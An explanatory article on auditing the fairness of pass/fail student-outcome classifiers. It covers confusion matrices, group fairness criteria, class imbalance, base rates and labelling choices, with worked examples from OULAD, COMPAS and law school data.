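# Class imbalance and the imbalance ratio in fairness audits of pass/fail classifiers

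## What does a fairness audit of a pass/fail classifier measure?

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of two classes. In education the classes are often pass and fail, and the classifier uses what a college knows about a student at enrolment or partway through a term to predict whether the student will pass a course or finish a programme. Colleges use such predictions in early warning systems, software that gives academic advisers a list of students who look likely to fail so that someone can offer help in time. A fairness audit compares the classifier's predictions and errors across groups of students, such as women and men, or domestic and international students.

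The comparison is harder when the data have a class imbalance, meaning that one of the two true outcomes is more common than the other. Pass/fail data often do. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used five educational datasets, and the better outcome was more common in all five, with ratios from 1.35:1 to 8.07:1. In such data, an average over all students mostly reflects the students who do well.

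A pass/fail classifier can make two kinds of error, and they hurt different people. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes both from the point of view of a public college in Ontario whose records the researchers studied. Advisers' lists leave out a student who will fail but is predicted to pass. A student who will pass but is predicted to fail takes up one of a limited number of advising slots and may feel singled out. The paper gives two composite students as examples. One is the first in her family to attend college and is managing well, but the model flags her largely because of her postal code and funding. The other is an international student who is struggling in his third language, but the model rates him as safe because most international students in past years finished.

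Their model, a stand-in for the system the college had bought, predicted success for 85.6% of international students and 70.4% of domestic students. Whether that 15.2-point gap is unfair depends on what share of each group actually succeeded and which students the model misclassified. An audit therefore needs separate measures of predicted success, actual success and the model's errors.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

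Most classifiers first give each student a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the student will pass. They then compare the score with a decision threshold and predict a pass above it and a fail below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a student who scores 0.55 is a predicted pass. If the threshold is raised to 0.6, the same student is a predicted fail. Raising the threshold lengthens the advisers' list, which then tends to include more of the students who will fail and more of those who won't.

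*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the standard result that if the score is the true probability, a threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest errors. That threshold is best only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that missing a failing student is three times as bad as flagging a passing one. If a student's probability of passing is p, predicting a pass has an expected loss of 3(1 − p) and predicting a fail has an expected loss of p, so predicting a pass is better only when p is above 0.75. An audit of pass/fail predictions therefore evaluates the score and the threshold together, and a college can change the result by moving the threshold, without changing the model.

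A fairness audit measures how well the predicted label, which the threshold determines, agrees with the "true" label, which is the recorded outcome. That record may be a poor guide to who needed help. At the Ontario college, success meant completing the programme within the permitted time, so students who ran out of money or transferred elsewhere counted as unsuccessful, as did those who failed academically. Predictions can also change the outcome. If an adviser sees a flag and helps the student, who then passes, the flag will look like a mistake. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the usual theory of classification assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. McConvey and colleagues had no record of which students had received support, so they could not correct for this effect.

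### One confusion matrix for each group

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the students in each of the four combinations of actual and predicted result. Let a be the number of students who pass and were predicted to pass, b the number who pass but were predicted to fail, c the number who fail but were predicted to pass, and d the number who fail and were predicted to fail. The four counts sum to n. In an early warning system, b counts the students who were flagged needlessly, and c counts those who fail without being flagged to advisers.

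In an invented cohort of 1,000 students, 680 pass and 320 fail. Group A has 600 students (450 passes and 150 fails) and group B has 400 (230 passes and 170 fails). In each group the classifier correctly predicts 90% of the passes and 60% of the fails.

| | Predicted pass | Predicted fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, truly pass | 405 (a) | 45 (b) | 450 |
| Group A, truly fail | 60 (c) | 90 (d) | 150 |
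| Group B, truly pass | 207 (a) | 23 (b) | 230 |
| Group B, truly fail | 68 (c) | 102 (d) | 170 |

Adding the two matrices cell by cell gives the matrix of the whole cohort, which is 612, 68, 128 and 192. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) also treat the overall matrix as the sum of one matrix per group in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*. An audit needs the separate matrices because the group results cannot be recovered from the total. For example, the 128 failing students whom the classifier missed could all belong to group B, in which case it would find all the failing students in A and only a quarter of those in B.

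Two groups give eight counts, and the measures below can be computed from these alone. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such measures oblivious because they depend only on group membership, the true outcome and the prediction. An auditor can compute them without access to the model, which helps when a vendor keeps it secret, but cannot tell from them why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues also set sampling error aside by assuming that groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", which is doubtful when classes are imbalanced.

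### Measures within a group

Each basic measure is a fraction computed from the four cells. The last column of the table shows what a gap between groups means for the group with the lower value.

| Measure | Formula | What a lower value means for a group's students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d)/n | A wrong prediction, of one kind or the other, is more likely |
| Pass recall | a/(a + b) | Students who will pass draw more needless flags |
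| Fail recall | d/(c + d) | Students who will fail go unnoticed more often |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[a/(a + b) + d/(c + d)] | The classifier is worse at telling passing students from failing ones |
| Pass precision | a/(a + c) | A prediction of pass is less safe to rely on |
| Fail precision | d/(b + d) | A flag more often lands on someone who would have passed |
| F1 for pass | 2a/(2a + b + c) | There are more errors, of either kind, for each correctly predicted pass |
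| F1 for fail | 2d/(2d + b + c) | There are more errors, of either kind, for each correctly predicted fail |
| Predicted pass rate | (a + c)/n | More of the group goes on the advisers' list, whatever the results turn out to be |

In the invented cohort, pass recall is 0.90 in both groups (405/450 in A and 207/230 in B), and fail recall is 0.60 in both (90/150 in A and 102/170 in B). Accuracy is 495/600 = 0.825 in A and 309/400 = 0.7725 in B. Students who will pass have the same chance of a correct prediction in either group, as do students who will fail, but accuracy is 5.25 points lower in B because a larger share of B's students fail.

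A model can also be about equally accurate for two groups but miss a much larger share of positive cases in one of them. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *FAIRMETRICS*, present an R package and try it on a model that predicts deaths within 28 days among hospital patients with respiratory failure. Accuracy was 0.87 for women and 0.88 for men, but the model missed 38% of the deaths among women and 62% of those among men.

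Recall and precision both use the number of students correctly predicted to fail, but divide it by different totals. Recall divides it by the number of students who failed, and precision by the number predicted to fail. An adviser with a list of students predicted to fail can only ask what share of them will fail (precision), since nobody yet knows the outcomes. A student who failed without hearing from an adviser has reason to ask what share of the students who failed had been predicted to fail (recall).

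Balanced accuracy and F1 each combine two of these fractions into one number. Balanced accuracy is the average of pass recall and fail recall. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, equivalently describes it as ordinary accuracy after weighting every case by the inverse of its class's share. Over the whole invented cohort, this weighting makes each failing student count 680/320 = 2.125 times as much as a passing one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, which simplifies to the formula in the table. The formula for the pass class omits cell d, so students whom the classifier correctly predicts to fail do not count toward that F1. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) lists comparisons of accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 between groups among its fairness measures. A gap in any of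 the three shows that the classifier performs differently between groups, but not which students are harmed.

Many papers instead choose one outcome as the positive class, compute recall, precision and F1 for that class, and report true and false positives. If pass is positive, pass recall is the true positive rate, and a failing student who is predicted to pass is a false positive. If fail is positive, the same student is a false negative. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and it can occur within a single paper. McConvey and colleagues treat predicted success as positive throughout, except in one ranking measure, which they compute with at-risk students as positive. The terms pass recall and fail recall keep their meaning whichever class is positive.

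### Criteria that compare groups

A group fairness criterion demands that one or more of these measures be equal across groups. Four criteria recur in nearly every audit.

Statistical parity (also demographic parity) holds when the predicted pass rate, (a + c)/n, is the same in every group. A gap means that a student from one group is more likely to be on the list than a student from another, regardless of who needed to be there. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues gave examples in which statistical parity holds but individuals are still treated in plainly unfair ways. Hardt and colleagues add that a college could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the percentages match. They also object, as does *Fairness Metrics* (2020), that statistical parity rules out a perfect classifier when the groups' true pass rates differ.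 In the invented cohort, a perfect classifier would predict that 75% of group A and 57.5% of group B pass. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source auditing library Fairlearn, gives the case for the criterion. If the recorded outcomes result from bias, or accurately reflect unjust conditions, then agreement with them is a weak defence of a classifier, and a measure that ignores them has some appeal.

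Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal recall across groups for the positive class only. They took the positive class to be the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. If pass is the positive class, a/(a + b) must be the same in every group, and a gap means that students who would pass are wrongly flagged more often in one group. If fail is the positive class, d/(c + d) must be the same, and a gap means that failing students in one group are more likely to miss out on help. Neither version constrains errors on students outside the positive class.

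Equalised odds, from the same paper, requires both a/(a + b) and d/(c + d) to be the same in every group. Authors usually write the second condition as equal false positive rates, c/(c + d), which is equivalent because that rate is one minus fail recall. The invented classifier satisfies equalised odds, but the Ontario model did not before any adjustment. Its pass recall was 0.937 for international students and 0.875 for domestic students, and its fail recall was 0.587 and 0.626 respectively. The model was more likely to predict success for international students than for domestic students with the same outcome, so international students who would succeed were less likely to be flagged needlessly, and those who would not were more likely to be missed.

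Predictive parity requires equal precision for the positive class. With pass as positive, a/(a + c) must be the same in every group, and a gap means that a prediction of "pass" is less reliable for one group than for another. *Fairness Metrics* notes that some authors also require equal precision for the negative class, here d/(b + d). An adviser would notice a gap in this second quantity first, seeing that students predicted to fail go on to pass more often in one group than in another.

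These criteria can conflict for the same classifier, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes both sides. Journalists at ProPublica compared error rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both sides had correct figures but disagreed about which measure should be equal across groups. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle.

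The criteria differ in what they hold fixed when comparing groups. Statistical parity holds nothing fixed. Equalised odds holds the true outcome fixed and compares predictions, while predictive parity holds the prediction fixed and compares outcomes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the corresponding families independence, separation and sufficiency. Equal accuracy does not fit neatly into any of them. Brzezinski and colleagues classify it under independence, and Smith and colleagues under "other criteria". The second classification seems better, since accuracy depends on the true outcome without holding it fixed.

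A classifier's results almost never match exactly across real groups, so an auditor reports the size of the gap. Le Quy and colleagues illustrate this with 100 students, 46 women and 54 men. The classifier correctly predicts 32 of the 36 women who pass and 38 of the 44 men who pass. Ten women and ten men fail, and it correctly predicts six of the women and five of the men. The gap between women and men is 0.014 in predicted pass rate, 0.025 in pass recall, 0.005 in pass precision and 0.10 in fail recall. Le Quy and colleagues report a larger gap in predicted pass rate because they count the six men wrongly predicted to fail instead of the five wrongly predicted to pass. The gap in fail recall is by far the largest, but it reflects a difference of one correctly predicted student.

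The result also depends on how the audit compares the groups. To express equalised odds as one number, Le Quy and colleagues add the two recall gaps and get 0.125, while Fairlearn takes the larger gap, which would be 0.10. Ratios can mislead more easily than differences. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* defines equal opportunity as a ratio of recalls, while Smith and colleagues use the share of positives that the model misses. Switching between these measures changes the ratio between groups but not the size of the difference. For the Ontario model, dividing domestic by international pass recall gives 0.93, which looks close to equality. Dividing the shares of successful students whom the model wrongly flagged, 12.5% for domestic and 6.3% for international students, gives almost 2.

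### Class imbalance, group size and base rates

The word "imbalance" can refer to three different features of the data. Class imbalance is a difference between the number of passes and fails, here 680 and 320. Group imbalance is a difference in group size, here 600 people in A and 400 in B. The third feature is unequal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its people who truly pass, (a + b)/n, which is 0.75 in A and 0.575 in B. It depends only on the students' true outcomes, so changing the classifier's predictions does not change it. Any of the three can occur without the others, as a few variations on the cohort show.

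| Cohort of 1,000 | Group A, pass/fail | Group B, pass/fail | All passes/fails | Group sizes | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classes are unequal | 340/160 | 340/160 | 680/320 | 500 and 500 | 0.68 and 0.68 |
| Only the group sizes are unequal | 300/300 | 200/200 | 500/500 | 600 and 400 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Only the base rates are unequal | 350/150 | 150/350 | 500/500 | 500 and 500 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
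| The running example | 450/150 | 230/170 | 680/320 | 600 and 400 | 0.75 and 0.575 |

In real data, too, base rates can differ widely when there is hardly any class imbalance. Chouldechova reports that 51% of the 3,696 black defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended, compared with 39% of the 2,454 white defendants. About 46% of all these defendants reoffended, so the classes are nearly balanced, even though the base rates differ by 12 percentage points and there are about 1.5 times as many black defendants as white ones. An analyst who checked only for class imbalance would find little cause for concern.

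The Ontario data have all three features. The test set held 24,400 domestic and 17,738 international students. McConvey and colleagues do not state the two groups' base rates beside their results, but they can be calculated from the published rates. If x is the share of domestic students who succeeded, their predicted success rate is 0.875x + 0.374(1 − x), the correct predictions of success plus the mistaken ones. Setting this equal to 0.704 gives x of about 0.66. The same calculation for international students gives about 0.85, so about 74% of all students succeeded. Most of the 15-point gap in predicted success therefore matches a gap in the recorded outcomes. This does not show whether those outcomes arose fairly, and the differences in recall remain.

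Published terms do not always distinguish the three features. Brzezinski and colleagues define the "imbalance ratio" as the share of positives, which would be 0.68 here with pass as positive, whereas many others divide the larger class by the smaller. Brzezinski and colleagues also define a "group ratio", the share of people in the protected group (the one the audit is meant to safeguard), which would be 0.40 if that group were B. In their experiment, they drew samples of 1,100 people from a census dataset on incomes and varied one ratio from 0.01 to 0.99 while holding the other at 0.5. Women and men had equal base rates in every sample, so the experiment isolates the effects of class imbalance and group size from those of unequal base rates.

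## Where does a 68 to 32 ratio come from, and what does it leave out?

The 680 passes and 320 fails in the invented cohort have the same proportions as a real dataset, the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD). It holds the backgrounds, assessment marks and daily clicks in the online learning system of students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues cleaned the data for *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) and counted 14,655 passes and 6,907 fails. That is 68.0% to 32.0%, or 2.12 passes for every fail.

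The 68 to 32 ratio depends partly on decisions about which records to keep and what to call a fail, and some of those decisions came before the survey. In *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) describe selecting seven modules, the university's word for courses, from the several hundred it offers. Each run of a module had to have more than 500 students, and the module had to have run at least twice, with data from the online system. It also had to have "a significant number of failing students". That last rule makes sense for data meant for predicting failure, but it means that the 32% cannot be used to estimate how often Open University students fail in general.

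The seven modules had 38,239 students. To protect their identities, Kuzilek and colleagues required at least five records to share each combination of gender, age band, region, deprivation band, previous education and disability. They set the anonymisation software to favour deleting unusual records over making their details less specific, which left 32,593 records. The 5,646 deleted records, about 15%, would mostly have belonged to students with rare combinations of these attributes, and an auditor would use the same attributes to form groups. The paper gives no outcomes for the deleted students, so readers can't tell from it whether the deletions changed the pass rate.

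The 32,593 records are registrations by 28,785 students (*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, 2026), so one person can contribute a fail and later a pass.

### Who counts as a fail?

OULAD gives each registration one of four final results. *MultiFAR* (Fazil and Albahlal, 2025) lists 12,361 passes, 3,024 distinctions, 7,052 fails and 10,156 withdrawals. Studies of pass/fail prediction usually merge the distinctions with the passes, for a total of 15,385. They differ in how they treat the withdrawals, which are almost a third of the data.

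Le Quy and colleagues dropped the withdrawals, following earlier fairness papers, and then dropped records with missing values. The first step left 22,437 records and the second left 21,562. By subtraction, the missing-value rule removed 730 passes and 145 fails. It removed proportionately more passes but changed the overall split only slightly. Omarbekova, Ramazan and colleagues (2026), in *A temporal attention-based hybrid deep learning model for student performance*, also dropped the withdrawals but gave students with no recorded deprivation band their own category. They kept all 22,437 records and report a split of about 69 to 31.

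The withdrawals matter far more. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, group them with the fails as students who did not succeed. That gives 15,385 passes and 17,208 fails, or 47.2% to 52.8%, so fails are now the majority. The table compares these rules with one of Fazil and Albahlal's prediction tasks, which sets passes against withdrawals and leaves out the fails. Its last two columns give the imbalance ratio (the larger class divided by the smaller) and the pass odds (passes divided by fails, or by whatever the study treats as the opposite of a pass).

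| Treatment of the four results | Passes | Opposite class | Pass share | Imbalance ratio | Pass odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop withdrawals and missing values | 14,655 | 6,907 | 68.0% | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Drop withdrawals only | 15,385 | 7,052 | 68.6% | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Drop fails, keep withdrawals | 15,385 | 10,156 | 60.2% | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Count withdrawals as fails | 15,385 | 17,208 | 47.2% | 1.12 | 0.89 |

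The right rule depends on what the prediction is for. Omarbekova and colleagues say they wanted to model outcomes among students who stayed to the end, and dropping the withdrawals is reasonable for that purpose. But an early warning system has to make predictions during the course, when nobody yet knows who will stay. Withdrawals account for 59% of the students who did not pass, and a college presumably wants its advisers to reach many of them. An audit on the cleaned data measures errors for a group of students the college could have identified only afterwards. Lê and colleagues warn about leakage, the use of information that would not have existed at the time of the prediction. They are referring to the model's inputs, but selecting students by what they did later seems open to much the same objection.

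Like the Ontario college's label, counting every withdrawal as a fail does not separate academic failure from other reasons for leaving. It also includes students who left before any warning could have reached them. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), a study of one run of one OULAD module, instead includes only students still enrolled on day 30 and measures how many went on to pass. A student who leaves on day 20 is excluded, while one who leaves on day 60 counts as not passing. This rule seems the most defensible for auditing a warning sent on day 30, since it covers the students about whom the classifier would have to make a prediction, though the ratio would then depend on the day chosen.

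Withdrawals can also change the comparison between groups. Suppose another 450 students had enrolled alongside the invented cohort and withdrawn, roughly the same proportion as in OULAD. Counting them as fails lowers the overall pass share from 68% to 47%, whichever group they belong to. If 150 of them belong to group A and 300 to group B, the base rates become 0.60 and 0.33, and the gap widens from 17.5 points to 27. If 350 belong to A and 100 to B, the base rates become 0.47 and 0.46, and the gap almost disappears. An auditor who receives data without the withdrawals cannot know which case applies.

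The ratio can change even when the label rule stays the same. *Failure Risk Prediction in a MOOC* (2025) also counts withdrawals as fails, but it uses only three of the seven modules, and passes are again a narrow majority there, at 51.4%. Dropping the withdrawals from its percentages gives 68 to 32 again. Casalino, Castellano and Zaza (2024), in *A New Dataset for Streaming Learning Analytics*, turned OULAD into a stream of about 1.7 million records, many for each student. Without the withdrawals, there are 5.85 records from passing students for every one from a failing student, presumably because students who keep studying leave more records. An audit of decisions about people should count people rather than records.

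Some labels do not use the final result. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* treats an OULAD student as passing in any week when their average mark so far is at least 40 out of 100, the university's pass mark. It sets every student's average to 50 before the first assessment, so there are no fails in those weeks.

A college also can't assume that last year's ratio will hold this year. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) reports exam results for four cohorts taking the same computing course, with pass-to-fail ratios of 64 to 36, 80 to 20, 37 to 63 and 61 to 39. An auditor who had seen only the 80 to 20 cohort would have assumed that fails were the rare class, but they were the majority in the 37 to 63 cohort.

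### Three ways to write the same imbalance

Authors also differ in how they write the ratio down. Here are three conventions applied to the cleaned OULAD data.

| Convention | If pass is positive | If fail is positive | Value for equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class divided by smaller | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1 |
| Positive class to negative class | 2.12:1 | 1:2.12 | 1:1 |
| Positive class as a share of all cases | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

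Dividing the larger class by the smaller gives the same number whichever class is called positive, but it hides which outcome is more common. The OULAD data with withdrawals counted as fails have an imbalance ratio of 1.12, and they would have the same ratio if passes, rather than fails, made up 52.8% of cases. The odds of passing are 0.89, which is below 1 and so shows that fails are more common. Brzezinski and colleagues use "imbalance ratio" for the share of positives. If r is positives divided by negatives, that share is r/(1 + r), so a 68 to 32 ratio, with r about 2.12, gives 2.12/3.12, or 0.68. A reader who mistook an "imbalance ratio" of 0.68 for r would conclude that only about 40% of the cases were positive.

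Published ratios are sometimes reversed. One dataset records final marks out of 20 in mathematics and Portuguese at two Portuguese secondary schools. The survey by Le Quy and colleagues labels marks of 10 or more "High", makes that the positive class, and lists the Portuguese-language data as 1:5.49 under a heading that gives the order as positive to negative. That would make high marks rare, but the survey's own breakdown by sex and outcome puts 84.6% of the students in the "High" class, so the ratio should be 5.49:1. The mathematics ratio, listed as 1:2.04, is also reversed. The running text gives the Portuguese figure as 1:5.09, which does not match the breakdown in either direction.

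A 2022 evaluation of fairness measures by Le Quy and colleagues, which shares some authors with the earlier paper, corrects the order and gives 5.49:1. But it defines the labels "pass" and "fail" by listing marks below 10 first and marks of 10 or more second, so read literally, the low marks are passes. A careful reader can work out the intended meaning, but someone copying the ratio into a table of datasets might report 549 fails among 649 students when there were about 100. Omarbekova and colleagues write their OULAD split as 1:2.18, which is the correct ratio of at-risk to successful students. But they code success as class 1, so anyone who assumes that class 1 comes first will read the ratio backwards.

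*A Study on Data Imbalance* (Mecati, 2023) compares the Gini, Simpson and Shannon indexes of balance with an imbalance ratio. It applies them mainly to protected attributes such as sex, so they measure group imbalance more than class imbalance. With two classes, these indexes add little. The usual Gini index is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, which for 68 to 32 is 1 − 0.68² − 0.32² = 0.435, against a maximum of 0.5. The Shannon index, or entropy, is 0.904 bits against a maximum of 1. Both depend only on the pass share, and both have the same value for 32 to 68. The indexes are more useful with several categories, such as OULAD's four results or the combinations of outcome and group that Mecati also examines.

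### Moving the pass mark

OULAD includes the university's own result for each student, but in other education datasets the researchers set the cutoff themselves. Le Quy and colleagues split American pupils' reading scores from PISA, an international school test, at 500 because the mean was 497.6. A cutoff near the mean tends to produce fairly even classes, and the resulting ratio is only 1.35. For a dataset from three Indian colleges, they chose the labels "pass" and "good-and-higher", so a pass is the worse outcome.

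Even in the Portuguese data, where the line is at 10 out of 20, it is not quite settled how to treat a mark of exactly 10. *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024) labels marks above 10 as "High" and marks below 10 as "Low", which, as written, leaves students with exactly 10 unlabelled. Excluding these narrowest passes lowers the ratio of passes to fails and probably makes prediction easier, since the students closest to the line are likely to be the hardest to classify.

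Le Quy and colleagues tested the effect of the pass mark by moving it from 4 to 16 out of 20 in the same Portuguese data. (They describe this range as 25% to 75% of the maximum, but 4 and 16 are 20% and 80% of it.) All seven of their fairness measures changed. As the mark rose, the gap between the sexes in fail recall, the violation of equalised odds and ABROCA (the area between the two groups' ROC curves) tended to shrink. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity tended to get worse. Treatment equality, which compares the groups' ratios of needless flags to missed fails, showed neither trend. So a school that raised its pass mark could report a fairer or less fair model, depending on the measure, even though its students' marks had not changed.

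Le Quy and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but the numbers of students involved may partly account for it. Raising the pass mark turns passes into fails, so fail recall is calculated from more students in each group and pass recall from fewer. Because the paper reports the absolute size of these gaps, chance alone will nearly always produce some gap, and it tends to produce a bigger one when there are fewer students. The gap in fail recall should therefore shrink and the gap in pass recall grow even if the model treated women and men alike. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the predicted pass rate is calculated from everyone in the group, and that total stays the same when the pass mark changes.

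The experiment is also very small. It used 649 students and a single random split, with 70% for training and the remaining 195 or so for testing. At the usual pass mark of 10, only about 30 students in the test set would fail, divided between the sexes. The published fairness curves come from one type of model, a decision tree. Balanced accuracy rose with the pass mark for the decision tree and for AdaFair, a method that adjusts for fairness during training, but fell for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The authors call their results preliminary. The experiment is good evidence that an audit should state its pass mark and try others, but it gives little indication of which way any measure will move in another school.

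### What one ratio omits

Even if the label is sensible and the ratio is the right way round, the ratio describes all the students together, while a fairness audit compares groups. An overall ratio can hide large differences between groups, as it does in the law school data. These data come from a 1991 survey of students at 163 American law schools, and the outcome is whether a student passed the bar exam, which licenses lawyers to practise. Overall, there were 8.07 passes for every fail. Le Quy and colleagues report that 92.1% of white students and 72.3% of non-white students passed, which gives pass odds of 11.7 and 2.6 respectively.

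The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by each group's share of all the fails. Non-white students were 16% of the students but about 40% of the fails, so the overall figure is 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.60 × 11.7, or 8.07 allowing for rounding. In the invented cohort, the overall 2.125 combines pass odds of 3.0 in group A and 1.35 in group B. The difference between the sexes in the cleaned OULAD data is much smaller. The survey's breakdown implies pass odds of about 2.3 for women and 2.0 for men.

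A ratio also doesn't show how many cases there are. The next table lists the education datasets from the two papers by Le Quy and colleagues, with every ratio written as better outcome to worse. The last column is calculated from the ratio and the number of students, and is approximate in most rows.

| Dataset | Students or records | Better outcome | Ratio | Cases with the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
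| Law school | 20,798 | Passes the bar exam | 8.07 | 2,293 |
| Portuguese schools, Portuguese | 649 | Mark of 10 or more | 5.49 | 100 |
| Indian colleges | 131 | "Good" or higher | 3.70 | 28 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data (a learning platform) | 480 | Medium or high grade | 2.78 | 127 |
| OULAD, cleaned | 21,562 | Pass or distinction | 2.12 | 6,907 |
| Portuguese schools, mathematics | 395 | Mark of 10 or more | 2.04 | 130 |
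| PISA reading, United States | 3,404 | Score of about 500 or more | 1.35 | 1,450 |

The law school data have the most extreme ratio but contain more than 2,000 fails. The Indian data have a much milder ratio of 3.70 but contain only about 28 students with the worse outcome, and dividing them by sex or setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer in each group. OULAD and the Portuguese mathematics data have almost the same ratio, but OULAD has about 53 times as many fails.

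Those two datasets also differ in how separable the classes are, meaning how well the available information distinguishes students who pass from students who fail. The survey trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on each dataset. Balanced accuracy was 0.936 for mathematics and 0.5 for OULAD, which is no better than giving everyone the same prediction. The imbalance ratios, 2.04 and 2.12, are too similar to explain this difference, but the inputs probably do. The Portuguese data include marks from earlier in the same school year, and the second-period mark has a correlation of more than 0.9 with the final one. The version of OULAD in the survey has mostly background facts such as region, previous education and number of earlier attempts.

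Student outcomes in OULAD are much easier to predict with better inputs. Omarbekova and colleagues added weekly activity in the online system and used a larger model, on data with nearly the same pass odds. They report an AUC of 0.95, meaning that the model scores a random successful student above a random at-risk student 95% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the model would work as an early warning. They describe a cutoff at day 150, around week 21, but also report that the model gave high weight to activity in weeks 25 to 32, which is hard to reconcile with that cutoff. Lê and colleagues found that information from after the cutoff, especially from assessments, can make early predictions on OULAD look better than they are.

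## How can a classifier look accurate and fair while finding no failing student?

Suppose a classifier predicts that every student in the invented cohort will pass. It is right about the 680 who do and wrong about the 320 who don't, so its accuracy is 0.68. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction is called a constant classifier. If it always predicts the more common outcome, its accuracy equals that outcome's share of the data, called the majority baseline. For an imbalance ratio of r, the baseline is r/(r + 1), which is 0.68 for the cohort and 0.89 for the law school data, where there are 8.07 passes per fail.

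This classifier also perfectly satisfies statistical parity, equalised odds and both versions of equal opportunity, because in both groups its predicted pass rate is 1, its pass recall is 1 and its fail recall is 0. The table compares it with the earlier classifier, which correctly predicts 90% of passes and 60% of fails in each group.

| | Everyone predicted to pass | Earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|
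| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Failing students found | 0 of 320 | 192 of 320 |
| Passing students flagged | 0 of 680 | 68 of 680 |
| Gap in pass recall | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in fail recall | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in predicted pass rate | 0 | 0.0875 |
| Gap in accuracy | 0.175 | 0.0525 |
| Gap in pass precision | 0.175 | 0.118 |

An auditor who looked only at statistical parity would prefer the classifier that predicts a pass for everyone. The auditor could detect this classifier from its balanced accuracy, which is always 0.5 because a constant classifier has a recall of 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The classifier also has gaps between groups in accuracy and pass precision, but these come only from the groups' different pass rates. When everyone is predicted to pass, both measures equal the group's pass rate.

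### Constant predictions in published results

In the dataset survey by Le Quy and colleagues, the logistic regression for OULAD was a constant classifier that predicted a pass for every student. Its accuracy was 0.6751, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.5. Of the roughly 6,470 students in the test set, about 2,100 failed, and the model missed all of them. Pass recall was 1.0 and fail recall 0.0 for both women and men, so the gaps in statistical parity and equalised odds were both 0.0. Le Quy and colleagues describe these zeros as the "best value" on each fairness measure. They also name OULAD among the three datasets with the worst balanced accuracy, but do not connect the two findings.

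The other two datasets show the same pattern with the classes reversed, so the positive class is the rarer one. The positive class is default in a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, and readmission within 30 days in a dataset of hospital patients with diabetes. The model predicted no defaults and no early readmissions. Its accuracies were 0.7822 and 0.7584, and the gaps between the sexes were again zero.

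The model for a fourth dataset in the survey, the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters, also had an equalised odds gap of 0.0, because it predicted every case in the test set correctly. This perfect model therefore had the same equalised odds score as the three useless ones. It did worse than them on statistical parity, with a gap of 0.1714, because white candidates had in fact been promoted more often.

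The constant predictions for OULAD probably came from the usual threshold of 0.5. When two-thirds of students pass, a model that uses only background facts may never estimate a student's chance of passing below 0.5. The scores did vary between students, since ABROCA, which is computed from them, was slightly above zero. A high enough threshold would therefore have flagged some students, and at 0.75 the same model might have produced a usable list.

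These results date from 2021 and come from one simple model and one random split. They illustrate a weakness in the measures but are not a reliable guide to how predictable OULAD is.

### When the fairest model is the constant one

Le Quy and colleagues (2022) compared six models on the law school data, two of which were designed to be fair. One of these, AdaFair, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives extra weight to misclassified people from whichever group is faring worse. It had an accuracy of 0.8921, a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and gaps of 0.0 between groups in predicted pass rate and both recalls. Only a model that predicts a pass for everyone fits these figures. Le Quy and colleagues call AdaFair the best model on the fairness measures, while noting its low balanced accuracy.

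The table compares AdaFair with three other models from the evaluation and with the logistic regression from the earlier survey. The last column is calculated from accuracy and balanced accuracy, except for the logistic regression, whose value comes from the published recalls.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in predicted pass rate | Sum of the two recall gaps | Share of failing students found |
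|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.819 | 0.778 | 0.525 | 0.811 | 73% |
| Agarwal's method (designed to be fair) | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 32% |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.626 | 0.194 | 0.504 | 27% |
| Support vector machine | 0.893 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.6% |
| AdaFair | 0.892 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

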